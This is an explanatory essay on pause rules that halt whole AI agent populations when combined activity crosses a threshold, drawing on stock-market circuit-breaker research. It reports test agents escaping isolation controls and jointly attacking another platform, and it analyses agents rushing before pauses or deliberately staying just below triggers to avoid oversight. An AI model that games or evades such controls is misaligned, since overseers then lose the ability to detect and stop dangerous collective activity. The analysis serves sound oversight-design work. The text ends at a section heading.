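# How AI agents may respond to a pause rule they know about: rushing, staying just below the trigger, and the design of thresholds

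## What a pause rule for many AI agents is

A pause rule for AI agents stops or slows a whole population of agents when a measure of their combined activity crosses a set level. An AI agent here is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions such as sending messages, running code, placing orders and changing records. An agent population is a large number of agents acting in a shared environment, such as a company network or an online marketplace. The agents may belong to one owner or several. The idea of a pause rule comes from stock exchanges, which halt all trading after a large fall in prices.

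Agents can learn about such a rule from their owners' instructions or from the marketplace operator, if it publishes the rule, and they can roughly estimate the trigger level from a few past pauses. This is a problem for the overseer (whoever runs the rule), who will usually have set that level by studying how the agents behaved before any rule existed. Agents that take the rule into account may rush to finish their work before a pause, or may keep their combined activity just below the trigger. Both responses change the activity on which the rule is based, so the rule may provoke some of the dangerous collective activity it was meant to prevent, or fail to detect it.

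The case for watching a total at all rests on harms that no single agent produces. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal cyber-security tests got round the controls isolating them from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* gives the figures from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Roughly 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. That is some 58 messages and files per agent, a modest number for one busy agent. The sum is what stands out. (OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards.)

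There is also a theoretical reason to care about sheer numbers. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue goals nobody intended, which break into computers in order to run more agents. Their equation is

τ · dN/dt = N · [κ · p(N) − μ]

where N is the number of active agents, p(N) the chance that a joint attempt to add agents succeeds, κ the average number added per existing agent after a success, and μ the fraction of agents lost during one attempt, which lasts a time τ. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. If each attempt loses a tenth of the agents and a success adds one new agent for every two existing ones, joint attempts must succeed more than 20 percent of the time. For agents working alone the chance of success does not depend on N, so size makes no difference. When collaboration raises p(N) with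 N, there is a critical size: a population below it dwindles and one above it takes off, with no change in what any individual agent can do. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim to predict where the critical size lies. Their own remedy is to deploy larger populations gradually, which they call population pacing, and they do not propose a pause rule. The model supports measuring something about the whole population, but it gives no help in choosing a number.

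### The stock-market original

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) recounts how, after US share prices collapsed on 19 October 1987, a presidential task force called the Brady Commission recommended a trading halt covering the whole market. The exchanges had one in place in 1988. It stops trading in all stocks and the derivatives tied to them when the S&P 500 share index falls far enough below the previous day's close. According to the paper, a fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day. An earlier version measured falls in points on the Dow Jones index. After a halt in October 1997, the redesigned rule used percentages and allowed considerably larger falls.

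### The parts of a pause rule

Anyone writing such a rule for agents has to decide six things. The table lists them next to an invented example used throughout. In the example, 1,000 agents take outward actions, which are actions that affect something beyond the agent's own workspace, such as sending a message, making a payment or calling another firm's system. Together, the agents take an average of 8,000 outward actions per hour, and the hourly total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000.

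| Part | What the overseer decides | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured total | What to count, and over which agents | Outward actions by all 1,000 agents |
| Window | The period the count covers | One hour |
| Threshold | The level that triggers the pause | More than 10,000 |
| Scope | What stops and what may continue | All outward actions by all 1,000 agents |
| Length | How long the pause lasts | Two hours |
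| Restart | Who or what ends it | The clock |

The threshold of 10,000 is two standard deviations above the average. If hourly totals follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of hours, or one in 44, will exceed it. Assuming each hour's total is independent of the one before, this rule would stop everything roughly every two days when nothing is wrong, which is called a false pause.

A standard deviation of 1,000 for the total is large, given that the average agent takes eight actions an hour. If the agents acted independently, each would need a standard deviation of about 32, four times its own average. More likely, the agents get busy at the same times because they respond to the same events. Real populations may well behave like that, so a high total can have a harmless common cause.

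The window and scope are also less simple than the table suggests. A window can restart every hour on the hour or always cover the last sixty minutes. If it restarts, 6,000 actions just before the hour and 6,000 just after fall into different counts, and both counts could stay below 10,000. A rolling window would count both bursts together. Scope is even harder to define, because an overseer who writes "all activity stops" must still specify where the stop takes effect. An agent may already have sent a payment instruction to another system when the pause begins, and the Gulf News opinion piece *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction. The article also reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models,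 because ending the agents' own processes may not be enough.

How a pause ends matters to the agents as well as to the overseer. If the pause ends on a timer, an agent can work out in advance what it will lose by being caught, but it can't do this if a person has to investigate before work restarts.

### Two proposals

The fuller of the two comes from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task that people routinely do) will first appear as a network of more limited agents that buy and delegate skills among themselves. It proposes that such agents trade in a controlled market, with circuit breakers among the safeguards. The suggested triggers include volatility, rapid increases in the frequency of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an anomalous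 share of resources, and the rate at which the network produces new tools. The lowest tier of response raises transaction costs or limits request rates for particular fast-moving agents or sub-markets, and the highest pauses all non-essential agent activity across the system. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes once the anomaly has been classified and, where necessary, contained.

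Tomašev and colleagues write that advanced agents will probably "skirt precisely below static thresholds", for instance by throttling their own bursts of transactions. They base this prediction on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. They conclude that overseers should use changing and hidden metrics, as financial auditors do, and withhold the details of the monitoring from all agents in the market. They offer no experiment in which agents stayed just below a threshold, and they do not discuss whether agents might speed up ahead of a halt.

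The second proposal is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared for the Australian government. The report proposes population-wide breakers against three separate dangers in settings where several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.

One danger is that agents exhaust a shared resource, such as credits for an online service or the water in a reservoir. The measure is then the agents' combined consumption, and crossing a threshold brings rate limits, then throttling, then a system-wide pause. Another danger is that many agents make the same move at once. In an insurance or energy market, a small price cut by one seller might attract a mass of buying agents, and that seller's response might then send them all to another. To detect this,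 Reid and colleagues would monitor how many agents switch between sellers and how closely their actions correlate, and respond with pauses or rate limits. Correlation has to be measured separately from volume, because a thousand agents can act alike without any of them being unusually busy.

The remaining danger is collusion, such as sellers' pricing agents settling on high prices even though the shared rules forbid it. The monitoring would check for synchronised price moves, bids that reinforce one another, and matching shifts in supply or demand among supposedly independent agents. These signals can also trigger a circuit breaker, which in the worked example suspends only the colluding agents from trading.

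They treat anticipation much as the DeepMind researchers do. They say the resource breaker's trigger conditions must be "opaque to participants" so that agents do not game them, and their discussion of circuit breakers also leaves out agents that rush to act before a pause. Neither proposal gives a threshold, a time window or a length of pause, so an overseer could not yet apply either as a rule.

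I would expect opacity to matter less for a resource limit than Reid and colleagues suggest.

If the threshold is the amount of water a reservoir can sustainably supply, agents that keep their total use just below it are doing what the overseer wants. Hiding the threshold makes more sense when the total is only a sign of the danger, as a surge of messages may be a sign of a coordinated attack.

### Whether anyone uses such a rule

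No overseer appears to run a rule of this kind across a whole agent population today. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need development. Reid and colleagues write that a halt for agents that meet on the open internet would have to work across platforms, and that no standards body has brought the operators together to build one. They add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting the agents. A single firm or marketplace faces fewer obstacles and could run a private rule without outsiders hearing of it, so the lack of public examples doesn't prove that no such rule exists.

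Legislators have so far focused on the ability to halt AI systems. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". As IT Brew describes them, neither bill specifies a measured total that would trigger a halt. Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today".

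Firms can already buy breakers that stop a single faulty agent. These are easy to confuse with a pause rule for many agents because both are described in the same terms. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a product that, according to its maker, revokes one agent's access and leaves every other agent running. The security company CrowdStrike sells a tool that shuts down a chosen agent, stops it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Some breakers work automatically, such as a design in the preprint *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) that marks an agent as unavailable after three consecutive delivery failures and sends its tasks elsewhere until it has repaired itself.

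In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it". A threshold on a population total is meant to settle that in advance, at least when the problem is the agents' combined activity. Whether an agent keeps working under a single-agent breaker depends largely on its own conduct, but an agent can do almost nothing by itself to prevent a population-wide pause. In the running example, the average agent contributes only eight actions out of 8,000, and the pause stops it however well it has behaved.

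### Rushing and staying just below

Rushing raises the current hour's total and can itself trigger the pause. Suppose an hour is on course for 9,500 actions and the agents can tell. If 600 of them each bring forward one action from the next hour, the total reaches 10,100 and the pause begins. Without the rule, the hour would have passed normally with 9,500 actions. Writers on finance call the tendency of a known threshold to draw activity towards itself the magnet effect, and Chen and colleagues derive a version of it for share prices.

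Agents that stay just below the trigger lower the hourly total. Suppose that another hour would have brought 10,800 actions. If the agents put off 900 of them, the total is 9,900 and there is no pause. It is far from obvious that a thousand agents with different owners could manage this, since each would have to hold back while trusting the others to do the same. If they did, the overseer's log would show bunching, an unusually large number of hours with totals just under 10,000.

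Rushing and staying just below the trigger call for different fixes. Rushing causes pauses that the overseer's earlier data did not predict, so the overseer may need a higher threshold or a milder pause. Staying just below causes too few pauses, and a higher threshold would only let the agents do more without triggering one. Both responses can also occur in the same population, at different hours or among different owners' agents, and the upward and downward shifts in the hourly total then partly cancel. An overseer who checked only the average hourly total could find it still close to 8,000 and wrongly conclude that the agents were ignoring the rule.

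## What an agent gains by acting before a pause

Take an agent that has work planned for later and knows a pause might come first. It can wait, or it can do the work now. Doing it now carries a cost of haste, c, because the agent may have to act on less information, accept a worse price or skip a check. Waiting costs nothing unless the pause arrives before the planned time. If that happens, the agent suffers the pause loss, L, perhaps a missed deadline or a half-finished job that has to start again. Let p be the chance that the pause arrives first. Waiting then costs p × L on average, while rushing costs c for certain, so rushing pays when

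p × L > c, which is the same as p > c/L.

c and L have to be in the same unit, such as money or points on whatever measure the agent is trying to do well on. Only their ratio matters. An agent that would lose ten times as much from the pause as from rushing does better by rushing once the chance of a pause exceeds one in ten.

This condition assumes that early actions finish before the pause takes effect. If there is a chance q that the pause will stop the early actions too, the expected loss from rushing is c + qL and the condition becomes (p − q) × L > c. When q equals p, the agent gains nothing by acting early. In the running example, suppose the pause begins at the end of any hour in which the count exceeded 10,000. Everything done within that hour then finishes before the pause, so q is zero.

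### How a few early actions can set off a general rush

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has three actions planned for the next hour that it could take now. Rushing all three lowers its payoff by 1, and a pause before it has taken them lowers its payoff by 10. Rushing therefore breaks even when p, the probability of a pause, is 0.1.

If nobody rushes, p is the rate of false pauses, 0.023. An agent then loses 0.23 on average by waiting and 1 by rushing, so it waits. If everybody rushes, the average total rises by 3,000 to 11,000, which puts the threshold one standard deviation below the average instead of two above it. The chance of a pause rises to 0.84 and the expected loss from waiting rises to 8.4, so an agent with the same c and L does better to rush.

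| Agents that rush | Average total | Chance of a pause (p) | Average cost of waiting (p × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 0.023 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 8,300 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 8,600 | 0.081 | 0.81 |
| 240 | 8,720 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 8,900 | 0.136 | 1.36 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 0.309 | 3.09 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 0.841 | 8.41 |

Rushing becomes worthwhile for an agent when about 24 percent of the agents rush. For p to reach 0.1, the average total must be 1.28 standard deviations below the threshold, or about 8,720. That takes about 720 extra actions, or three each from 240 agents. If fewer than 240 rush, each of them loses 1 to avoid an average loss of less than 1, and would do better to wait. If more than 240 rush, every agent still waiting would do better to join them, and each one that does raises p for the rest. Both extremes, all waiting and all rushing, are therefore stable, meaning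 that no single agent gains by switching.

An agent also has no reason to hold back to keep the total down, because three extra actions raise p by at most about 0.001. They do harm only when many agents make the same choice.

How easily a population tips into rushing depends on c/L. With c at 1, it takes only about 12 percent of the agents to tip the population if L is 20 instead of 10, and about 39 percent if L is 5. If L is 100, so that c/L is 0.01, the ordinary 2.3 percent chance of a pause is enough to make rushing worthwhile, and rushing is the only stable outcome. If c/L is above 0.84, an agent does better to wait even when all the others rush. With c still at 1, the population can therefore settle either way for any L between about 1.2 and 44. If an overseer can lower L, a rush becomes less likely even if the threshold stays the same.

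Real agents will differ in how much they would lose from a pause. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 have urgent work, with L = 100, and the other 750 have L = 10. The urgent agents rush whatever the others do, which raises the average total to 8,750 and p to 0.106. This p is just above the break-even value for the other 750, so they rush too. With only 100 urgent agents, p would rise only to 0.045 and the other 900 would wait. An overseer who looked only at the average agent could miss this effect.

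The agents can't keep the total at 11,000 actions an hour for long, because they would otherwise have taken the 3,000 extra actions in the next hour.

The calculation so far also assumes that p is the same every hour, but an agent that can watch the count build up can estimate p for the current hour. Suppose that half an hour in, the agents can forecast the hour's total with a standard deviation of 500, and the forecast is 9,500. The chance of a pause is then 16 percent, so rushing is worthwhile even for an agent that expects nobody else to do it. The same is true whenever the forecast is above about 9,360, which would happen in nearly 6 percent of hours (the forecasts must vary with a standard deviation of about 866 for the overall standard deviation to stay at 1,000). In those hours everyone rushes, and 3,000 extra actions are almost certain to carry the total over the threshold. Counting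 also the few hours that cross it without warning, the population would pause in about one hour in 16, compared with the one in 44 that the overseer expected from old records.

### Traders who fear missing their chance

In finance, Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in a theoretical model that the prospect of a trading halt can lead traders to trade earlier, at a worse moment than they would otherwise have chosen, and that this can make prices more variable and exaggerate their movements (*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*). *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's later review for the British government, describes the motive as anxiety about losing the opportunity to trade, which grows as the price nears the limit.

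The traders in Subrahmanyam's model need to make certain trades for reasons outside the market. As Chen and colleagues describe it, they move those trades to earlier periods, when fewer people are ready to take the other side. They get a worse price as a result, which is the cost of haste. The pause loss is the harm from being unable to trade at all. These traders face much the same choice as the agents in the running example, except that their early trades also move the price that triggers the halt.

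Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) found some support for this in the laboratory, where mandated market closures led participants to trade earlier.

Subrahmanyam's paper also covers a second way to avoid a halt, which is to move to another market. Suppose an asset trades in a large main market and a smaller satellite market, and a circuit breaker halts trading in both. Subrahmanyam finds that when some traders move from the main market to the satellite, price variability and liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) fall in the main market and rise in the satellite. An overseer who watched only the main market would see it become calmer and might attribute that to the rule. AI agents could produce the same pattern if some of their work moved to systems that the measured total leaves out, so a fall in the total doesn't by itself show that the population has become less active.

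### A magnet effect without panic

Chen and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, the problem comes from positions that investors will be unable to adjust during the halt. No investor has a particular trade to complete or is trying to get ahead of the others. The early draft of their paper starts from a market with no imperfections, because they thought earlier work had assumed too much of its conclusion by starting with markets that already worked badly.

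The model covers one trading day, with a single stock that pays a dividend at the end. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast the dividend will grow, know that they disagree, and don't change their minds. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the stock is worth to each group, weighted by wealth. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock than their own money would cover. This borrowing is safe enough while the market is open, since they can sell a little whenever the price falls.

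With a rule that closes the market for the rest of the day if the price falls 5 percent, an optimist who is still in debt when the market closes can't sell as losses mount, and might lose everything. Investors in the model have logarithmic utility, which makes total loss infinitely bad, so no optimist will hold stock bought with borrowed money at closure. Only the pessimists are left to hold the shares the optimists give up, so the price must fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their wealth into stock. It ends up at the pessimists' valuation, even if they own only a small part of the market's wealth.

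Everyone can foresee this, so the effect begins well before the halt. The optimists start reducing their borrowing as the price approaches the threshold. The price then has to drop from the weighted average to the pessimists' valuation over a short stretch, so each piece of bad news moves the price further than usual. In the 2017 draft's main numerical example, the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and the pessimists value the stock 2 percent lower. Chen and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the way through the day, daily volatility reaches 6 percent at the threshold. Without a breaker, it never exceeds about 3.2 percent.

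Higher volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold within the next ten or thirty minutes, and they call this increase the magnet effect. The breaker has little effect on that likelihood when the price is far from the threshold. Its effect grows as the price gets closer, then vanishes at the very end, when the price is nearly certain to reach the threshold with or without a breaker. They warn that a designer who relies on data from before the breaker existed can "severely underestimate" how often it will trigger.

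Two features of the model are useful for thinking about agents. First, shorter halts raise volatility less. Three quarters of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold peaks at 4.5 percent instead of 6, because the closure would cover less of the day. Second, volatility increases most when pessimists own little, because the price then starts close to the optimists' valuation and has further to fall. A group can therefore have a large effect at the threshold even if it hardly matters at other times.

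The result also depends on the optimists needing to borrow. If Chen and colleagues add a large supply of safe bonds and make the optimists very wealthy, the optimists can own all the stock without debt. The optimists then set the price at closure, and the breaker can raise prices and lower volatility. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely in the US market, where they estimate that the supply of safe bonds is small relative to that of shares. Even in the standard case, the breaker makes daily price swings of more than 6 percent less common, although it makes swings of between 4.5 and 6 percent more common.

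Chen and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, with Hao Xing as a fourth author. It keeps the magnet effect but is more favourable to breakers overall. It concludes that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs. A halt prevents risk sharing, but it may save speculators money.

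For AI agents, L can include more than unfinished tasks. An agent may have open commitments, such as a standing offer to buy or a data transfer that another system is waiting on. Even if it has no task to hurry through, it would be unwise to leave these unattended for two hours. The careful response is to close them before the pause, which takes outward actions. If every agent in the running example needed two such actions, this precaution alone would raise the average hourly count from 8,000 to 10,000 actions and the chance of a pause from 2.3 percent to 50 percent.

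Chen's mechanism applies to agents only where reducing exposure creates the kind of activity the rule measures. In the stock market, the optimists' selling lowers the price, which has to fall far enough to attract buyers. A count of actions has no equivalent, so agents that reduce their exposure by doing less would lower the count and make a pause less likely.

Chen says in Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the threshold should be set in relation to the market's ordinary volatility and could backfire if it is too tight. A tight threshold also backfires in the running example. With a threshold of 9,000, one standard deviation above the average, p is 0.16 before anyone rushes, so rushing is the only stable outcome. With a threshold of 11,000, a rush sustains itself only if at least about 57 percent of the agents join it.

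### Runs on banks and markets

The two stable outcomes in the running example also appear in the standard model of bank runs, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. In that model, a bank has invested its depositors' money in assets that it can't sell quickly at full value. If depositors expect only those who need cash to withdraw, the others do well by waiting, and the bank can pay everyone who withdraws. If they expect a general withdrawal, each of them should withdraw before the money runs out. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a sound bank can fail because its depositors expect a run.

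*Liquidity and Financial Market Runs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2004) applies this reasoning to a stock market. Investors in the model worry that they may have to sell later, after others have sold and before prices have recovered. Dealers who have just bought a lot of stock will pay less for more of it. An investor who joins the run gets roughly the average price during it, while one who has to sell afterwards gets the lower price at its end. Enough investors may therefore choose to sell now that they start the run themselves. In this model, fear of a future need for cash causes the crisis, even if the need never arises.

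Neither model requires a pause rule. In both, a latecomer loses because the others have already used up the bank's cash or the dealers' willingness to buy. In the running example, it loses because the rule stops it. In all three cases, each agent has more to lose by waiting when more of the others act early, so a population can switch suddenly from calm to rushing even if its goals and circumstances haven't changed.

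Draus and Van Achter (2012), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs*, add a breaker to a model of this kind and find that its effect depends heavily on whether early sales go through. Investors can sell in an early round or a late one, and a shock may force them to sell in the late round. A very loose breaker changes nothing. If the breaker is tight and investors expect only a small loss from the shock, too few of them sell early to trigger a halt in the first round. They expect a halt in the second round, when they might need to sell, so some sell early to avoid it, which is the behaviour the breaker was supposed to stop.

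An intermediate breaker can work well if the expected loss is large, because so many investors then try to sell early that they trigger the halt in the first round. The halt blocks all the early sales, and in the late round only investors who need cash sell. Draus and Van Achter describe this as the best achievable outcome. In the notation above, q has risen to match p. If the expected loss is large and the breaker is very tight, it halts both rounds and nobody can trade.

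The rush in the running example would be harder to stop. Suppose the pause starts as soon as the count passes 10,000 instead of at the end of the hour. When everyone rushes, agents would take about 11,000 actions in the hour, so the pause blocks only the last 1,000 or so. If early actions are spread evenly through the hour, q is about 0.09. Rushing still saves an agent (0.84 − 0.09) × 10, or 7.5, at a cost of 1. Most of the rushed actions get through because they are needed to bring the count up to the threshold.

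The most recent model in this line is Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*. They ask where the threshold should be when the regulator can't tell sales by investors who need cash today from sales by those trying to get ahead of the others. If investors are likely to need cash today, the breaker should be loose, because a halt would block useful trades. If a future shock is moderately likely, there will be a lot of wasteful early selling, so the breaker should be tight. If a future shock is possible but improbable, a tight breaker does harm. It stops the price from falling far, which limits what early sellers lose (lowering c) and gives them more reason to sell early. Bongaerts and colleagues consider this consistent with the failure of China's circuit breaker, which had a tight threshold.

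An overseer of AI agents has the same difficulty telling urgent work from work brought forward. A pause could also lower c, the loss from acting in haste, if part of that loss comes from congestion, such as slow systems and worse prices when everybody acts at once, and the pause cuts the congestion short.

### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Much of the structure carries over to AI agents. They usually have work in progress, often with a deadline, that a pause would interrupt. The size of L depends on the terms of the pause. A two-hour stop may matter very little if the work is due tomorrow and a great deal if it is due in an hour. Acting early is worth something because many outward actions are hard to reverse. If an agent sends a payment before the pause, the pause doesn't bring the money back. If the overseer could undo whatever agents did just before a pause, q would rise and the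 reason to rush would largely disappear.

AI agents may have less to lose from rushing than the investors in the models do. A trader who sells at a bad price loses their own money. When an agent skips a check to pay a supplier quickly, its owner or the supplier bears the loss from any mistake, and the agent may give that loss little or no weight. If so, it will rush in cases where its owner, adding up all the costs, would have preferred it to wait.

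Agents also need to estimate p. They can do this fairly well if the marketplace displays a running total, but poorly if they only have a record of past pauses. A poor estimate can be dangerous because agents act on what they believe p to be. If 250 agents in the running example wrongly think the chance of a pause is 20 percent, they will rush and raise the true chance to about 11 percent. This gives agents that had estimated p correctly a reason to rush too.

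An agent may have an L of zero because it has no stake in finishing, or because it wants to finish but accepts a pause as a legitimate instruction and doesn't count it as a loss. Any downside to haste, however small, is then reason enough for it to wait. A rush can be prevented even if only some agents are like this. If 800 of the 1,000 accept the pause, the other 200 can add at most 600 actions, which gives a p of 0.08. That is below the break-even value of 0.1, so the 200 also do better to wait. If their work is very urgent, they may rush anyway and cause more pauses, but the 800 still have no reason to join them.

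All these models also assume that participants weigh probabilities and losses and choose the option with the smaller expected loss. AI agents might ignore a rule that is mentioned once in a long set of instructions, or react to the word "pause" far more strongly than any calculation would justify. An agent has a reason to rush when p × L > c, but only tests on actual agents can show whether it will.

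### When the agents are copies of one model

Companies often run many copies of the same AI model, and copies with similar tasks will tend to have similar values of c and L and similar estimates of p. In a varied population, a small rise in p might persuade only the agents with the most urgent tasks to act. Copies in the same situation may all cross the break-even point together, so the total could jump from 8,000 to 11,000 within an hour, with few early movers to warn the overseer. Because the copies share an estimate of p, an error in it would not average out as it might among agents built by different companies.

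Copies also differ if they take into account that the others will probably decide as they do. The earlier calculation assumed that a single agent could hardly change p. But a thousand copies that in effect make one decision face a 2.3 percent chance of a pause if they wait and an 84 percent chance if they rush. With c = 1 and L = 10, each copy expects to lose 0.23 by waiting and at least 1 by rushing, so they wait, even though everybody rushing is a stable outcome for agents that decide separately.

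This reasoning can prevent a rush even when separate agents would be certain to start one. Suppose c = 0.1 and L = 10, so c/L = 0.01. Suppose also that every agent loses an extra 1 in a pause, whether or not it rushed, because all its other work stops for two hours. A separate agent ignores that extra loss, which its own choice hardly affects, and rushes. Copies deciding as one would wait, because each would expect to lose 0.94 if they all rushed but only 0.25 if they all waited.

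The finance literature has a similar case, in which a large trader's own order could trigger a trading halt. In his review for the British government, Subrahmanyam summarises an argument he made in 1997 about investors with private information that will soon be out of date. Such an investor would like to place one big order at once, but places a smaller one if the big order might trigger the halt. Large traders therefore have a reason to stay under the threshold that small traders lack.

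A population of copies could respond in the same way. If the copies treat their combined total as theirs to control, they have less reason to rush and more reason to keep the total just below 10,000. An overseer who prevented a rush by running only copies of one model might therefore see fewer pauses only because the copies were staying just below the trigger.

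## Whether traders and investors rushed before known halts

Stock exchanges publish the levels at which they halt trading, so real markets offer a test of whether people rush when p × L exceeds c. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 report a magnet effect and 12 do not. Most of these studies concern limits on single stocks or futures contracts. Halts of a whole market are closer to a pause rule for an agent population, but they are rare. The US rule halted trading on only one day before 2020, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020).

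### New York, 27 October 1997

That Monday, US share prices fell after heavy losses in Asia. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow Jones index was 350 points, or 4.54 percent, below its previous close, and trading in stocks, options and index futures stopped for 30 minutes, until 3:06. A fall of 550 points would end trading for the day, and the index reached that threshold at 3:30. It had taken about five hours of trading to fall the first 350 points and 24 minutes to fall the next 200.

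Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, interviewed traders at the twelve most active brokerage firms and three large mutual fund groups for *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). They found mixed evidence that the first of the two halts attracted selling, but thought that fear of an early close may have sped up the fall before the second. With little time left, some sellers may have turned to index futures, where orders went through faster, and share prices then followed the futures down.

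The difference could be due to how much traders stood to lose by being caught in each halt. A trader caught by the first halt had to wait half an hour, but one caught by the second had to wait until the next morning. The staff saw little need for either halt. The market had fallen by 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found few signs that it was running out of buyers. They wanted much higher thresholds and a rule that would let the market close normally whenever possible.

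They also interviewed firms that used computer models to buy and sell many small baskets of shares. These firms said that the approaching halt had not made them sell more, or more often, because their models did not include it. The firms had an obvious interest in saying so. If they were right, automated traders can carry on as usual up to a published threshold when nobody has programmed them to account for it. An AI agent that has read the rule in its instructions differs because it can take the rule into account.

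*Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2000) used order records for 100 New York stocks and compared them with records from similar periods in July and September 1997. As the first halt approached, orders to sell immediately at the market price became larger and more numerous. Traders also cancelled more of their limit orders to buy, which are offers to buy only at a stated price or lower. Both changes fit a magnet effect, but Goldstein and Kavajecz say such changes are hard to distinguish from what happens in any steep fall.

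Their findings suggest another reason why the market fell the last 200 points so quickly. During the halt, traders cancelled more limit orders than they placed, so the market reopened with fewer orders to absorb sales. The same amount of selling would then have moved prices further, even if nobody was rushing to sell before the second halt.

### Why prices speed up on the way to a threshold

The difficulty that Goldstein and Kavajecz describe affects any study that starts from a halt and looks back at the minutes before it. A price that falls far enough reaches the threshold whether or not the threshold attracts it, and it will also tend to look as if it accelerated.

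A price can seem to accelerate towards the threshold for a trading halt even when nobody in the market knows about the threshold. Suppose an index moves up or down one point each minute on the toss of a fair coin, and trading stops if it falls to a certain level that nobody knows about. An analyst who looks only at the days on which trading stopped will find that the last two moves were always down. The last move had to be down for the index to reach the level. Before that move the index was one point above the level, and it must have come from two points above, because trading would already have stopped if it had been at the level itself. If the index started the day far above the level, the third-last move was down in three cases out of four.

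An overseer of AI agents could make the same mistake. Hours that end in a pause have unusually high activity, so their logs will show a surge whether or not any agent rushed.

To find out whether the threshold caused the surge, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. One approach is to look at days when the price fell just as far but no rule was in force. Sifat and Mohamad warn that such studies usually have low statistical power and can easily miss a real effect. They consider experiments the most promising alternative, although a laboratory market leaves out much of what moves a real one. In one such experiment, by Ackert and colleagues, traders facing a mandated closure traded earlier.

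### China, January 2016

China's rule took effect on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 percent from its previous close, all trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7 percent ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. and 7 percent at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached the 5 percent threshold at 9:42 a.m. and the 7 percent threshold at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The whole session lasted under half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day, after four trading days in which Chinese shares lost over 10 percent of their value.

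Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, analysed CSI 300 futures minute by minute, using the 624 complete minutes of those four days before the first level was reached. A further fall in the next minute did not become more likely as the index approached the lower trigger. Even very close to the trigger, prices fell in only about half of the minutes. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly either.

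Sudden jumps, meaning moves too large for the market's current volatility to explain, became more frequent. Jian and colleagues found 10 in the 624 minutes, or 1.6 percent, compared with 13 in 2,700 minutes, or 0.5 percent, over the ten trading days before the rule began. When the index was one percentage point nearer to the trigger, the chance of a jump in the next minute was about 1.2 percentage points higher, a large increase on the average of 1.6 percent.

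Jian and colleagues then repeated the analysis for five trading days in June 2015, when China had no such rule but the index fell more than 5 percent on two of the days. Jumps again became more frequent near the level where the trigger would have been, but the link was less than half as strong and not statistically significant. They infer that the rule probably caused the stronger link in 2016.

A rough calculation from the published figures shows that chance could easily account for the difference between the two periods. The study also covered futures on two other Chinese indexes, and neither shows a clear difference. For the index of 50 large Shanghai companies, the estimated link is stronger in the period without the rule.

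Their result for trading volume is closer to what rushing by AI agents would look like. Volume rose as the trigger approached, while the supply of limit orders stayed about the same. Jian and colleagues conclude that traders were in more of a hurry to trade, as Subrahmanyam's model predicts. But they did not report this test for June 2015, so the rise in volume might have occurred in any sharp fall.

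They also say that no major economic news arrived during the four days. That is debatable, because on 7 January the central bank set a weaker exchange rate for the yuan, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire the next day. Other researchers disagree about whether the 2016 halts had a magnet effect. Sifat and Mohamad's table lists one study that found the effect and another, using a comparison group, that did not.

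### The US halts of March 2020

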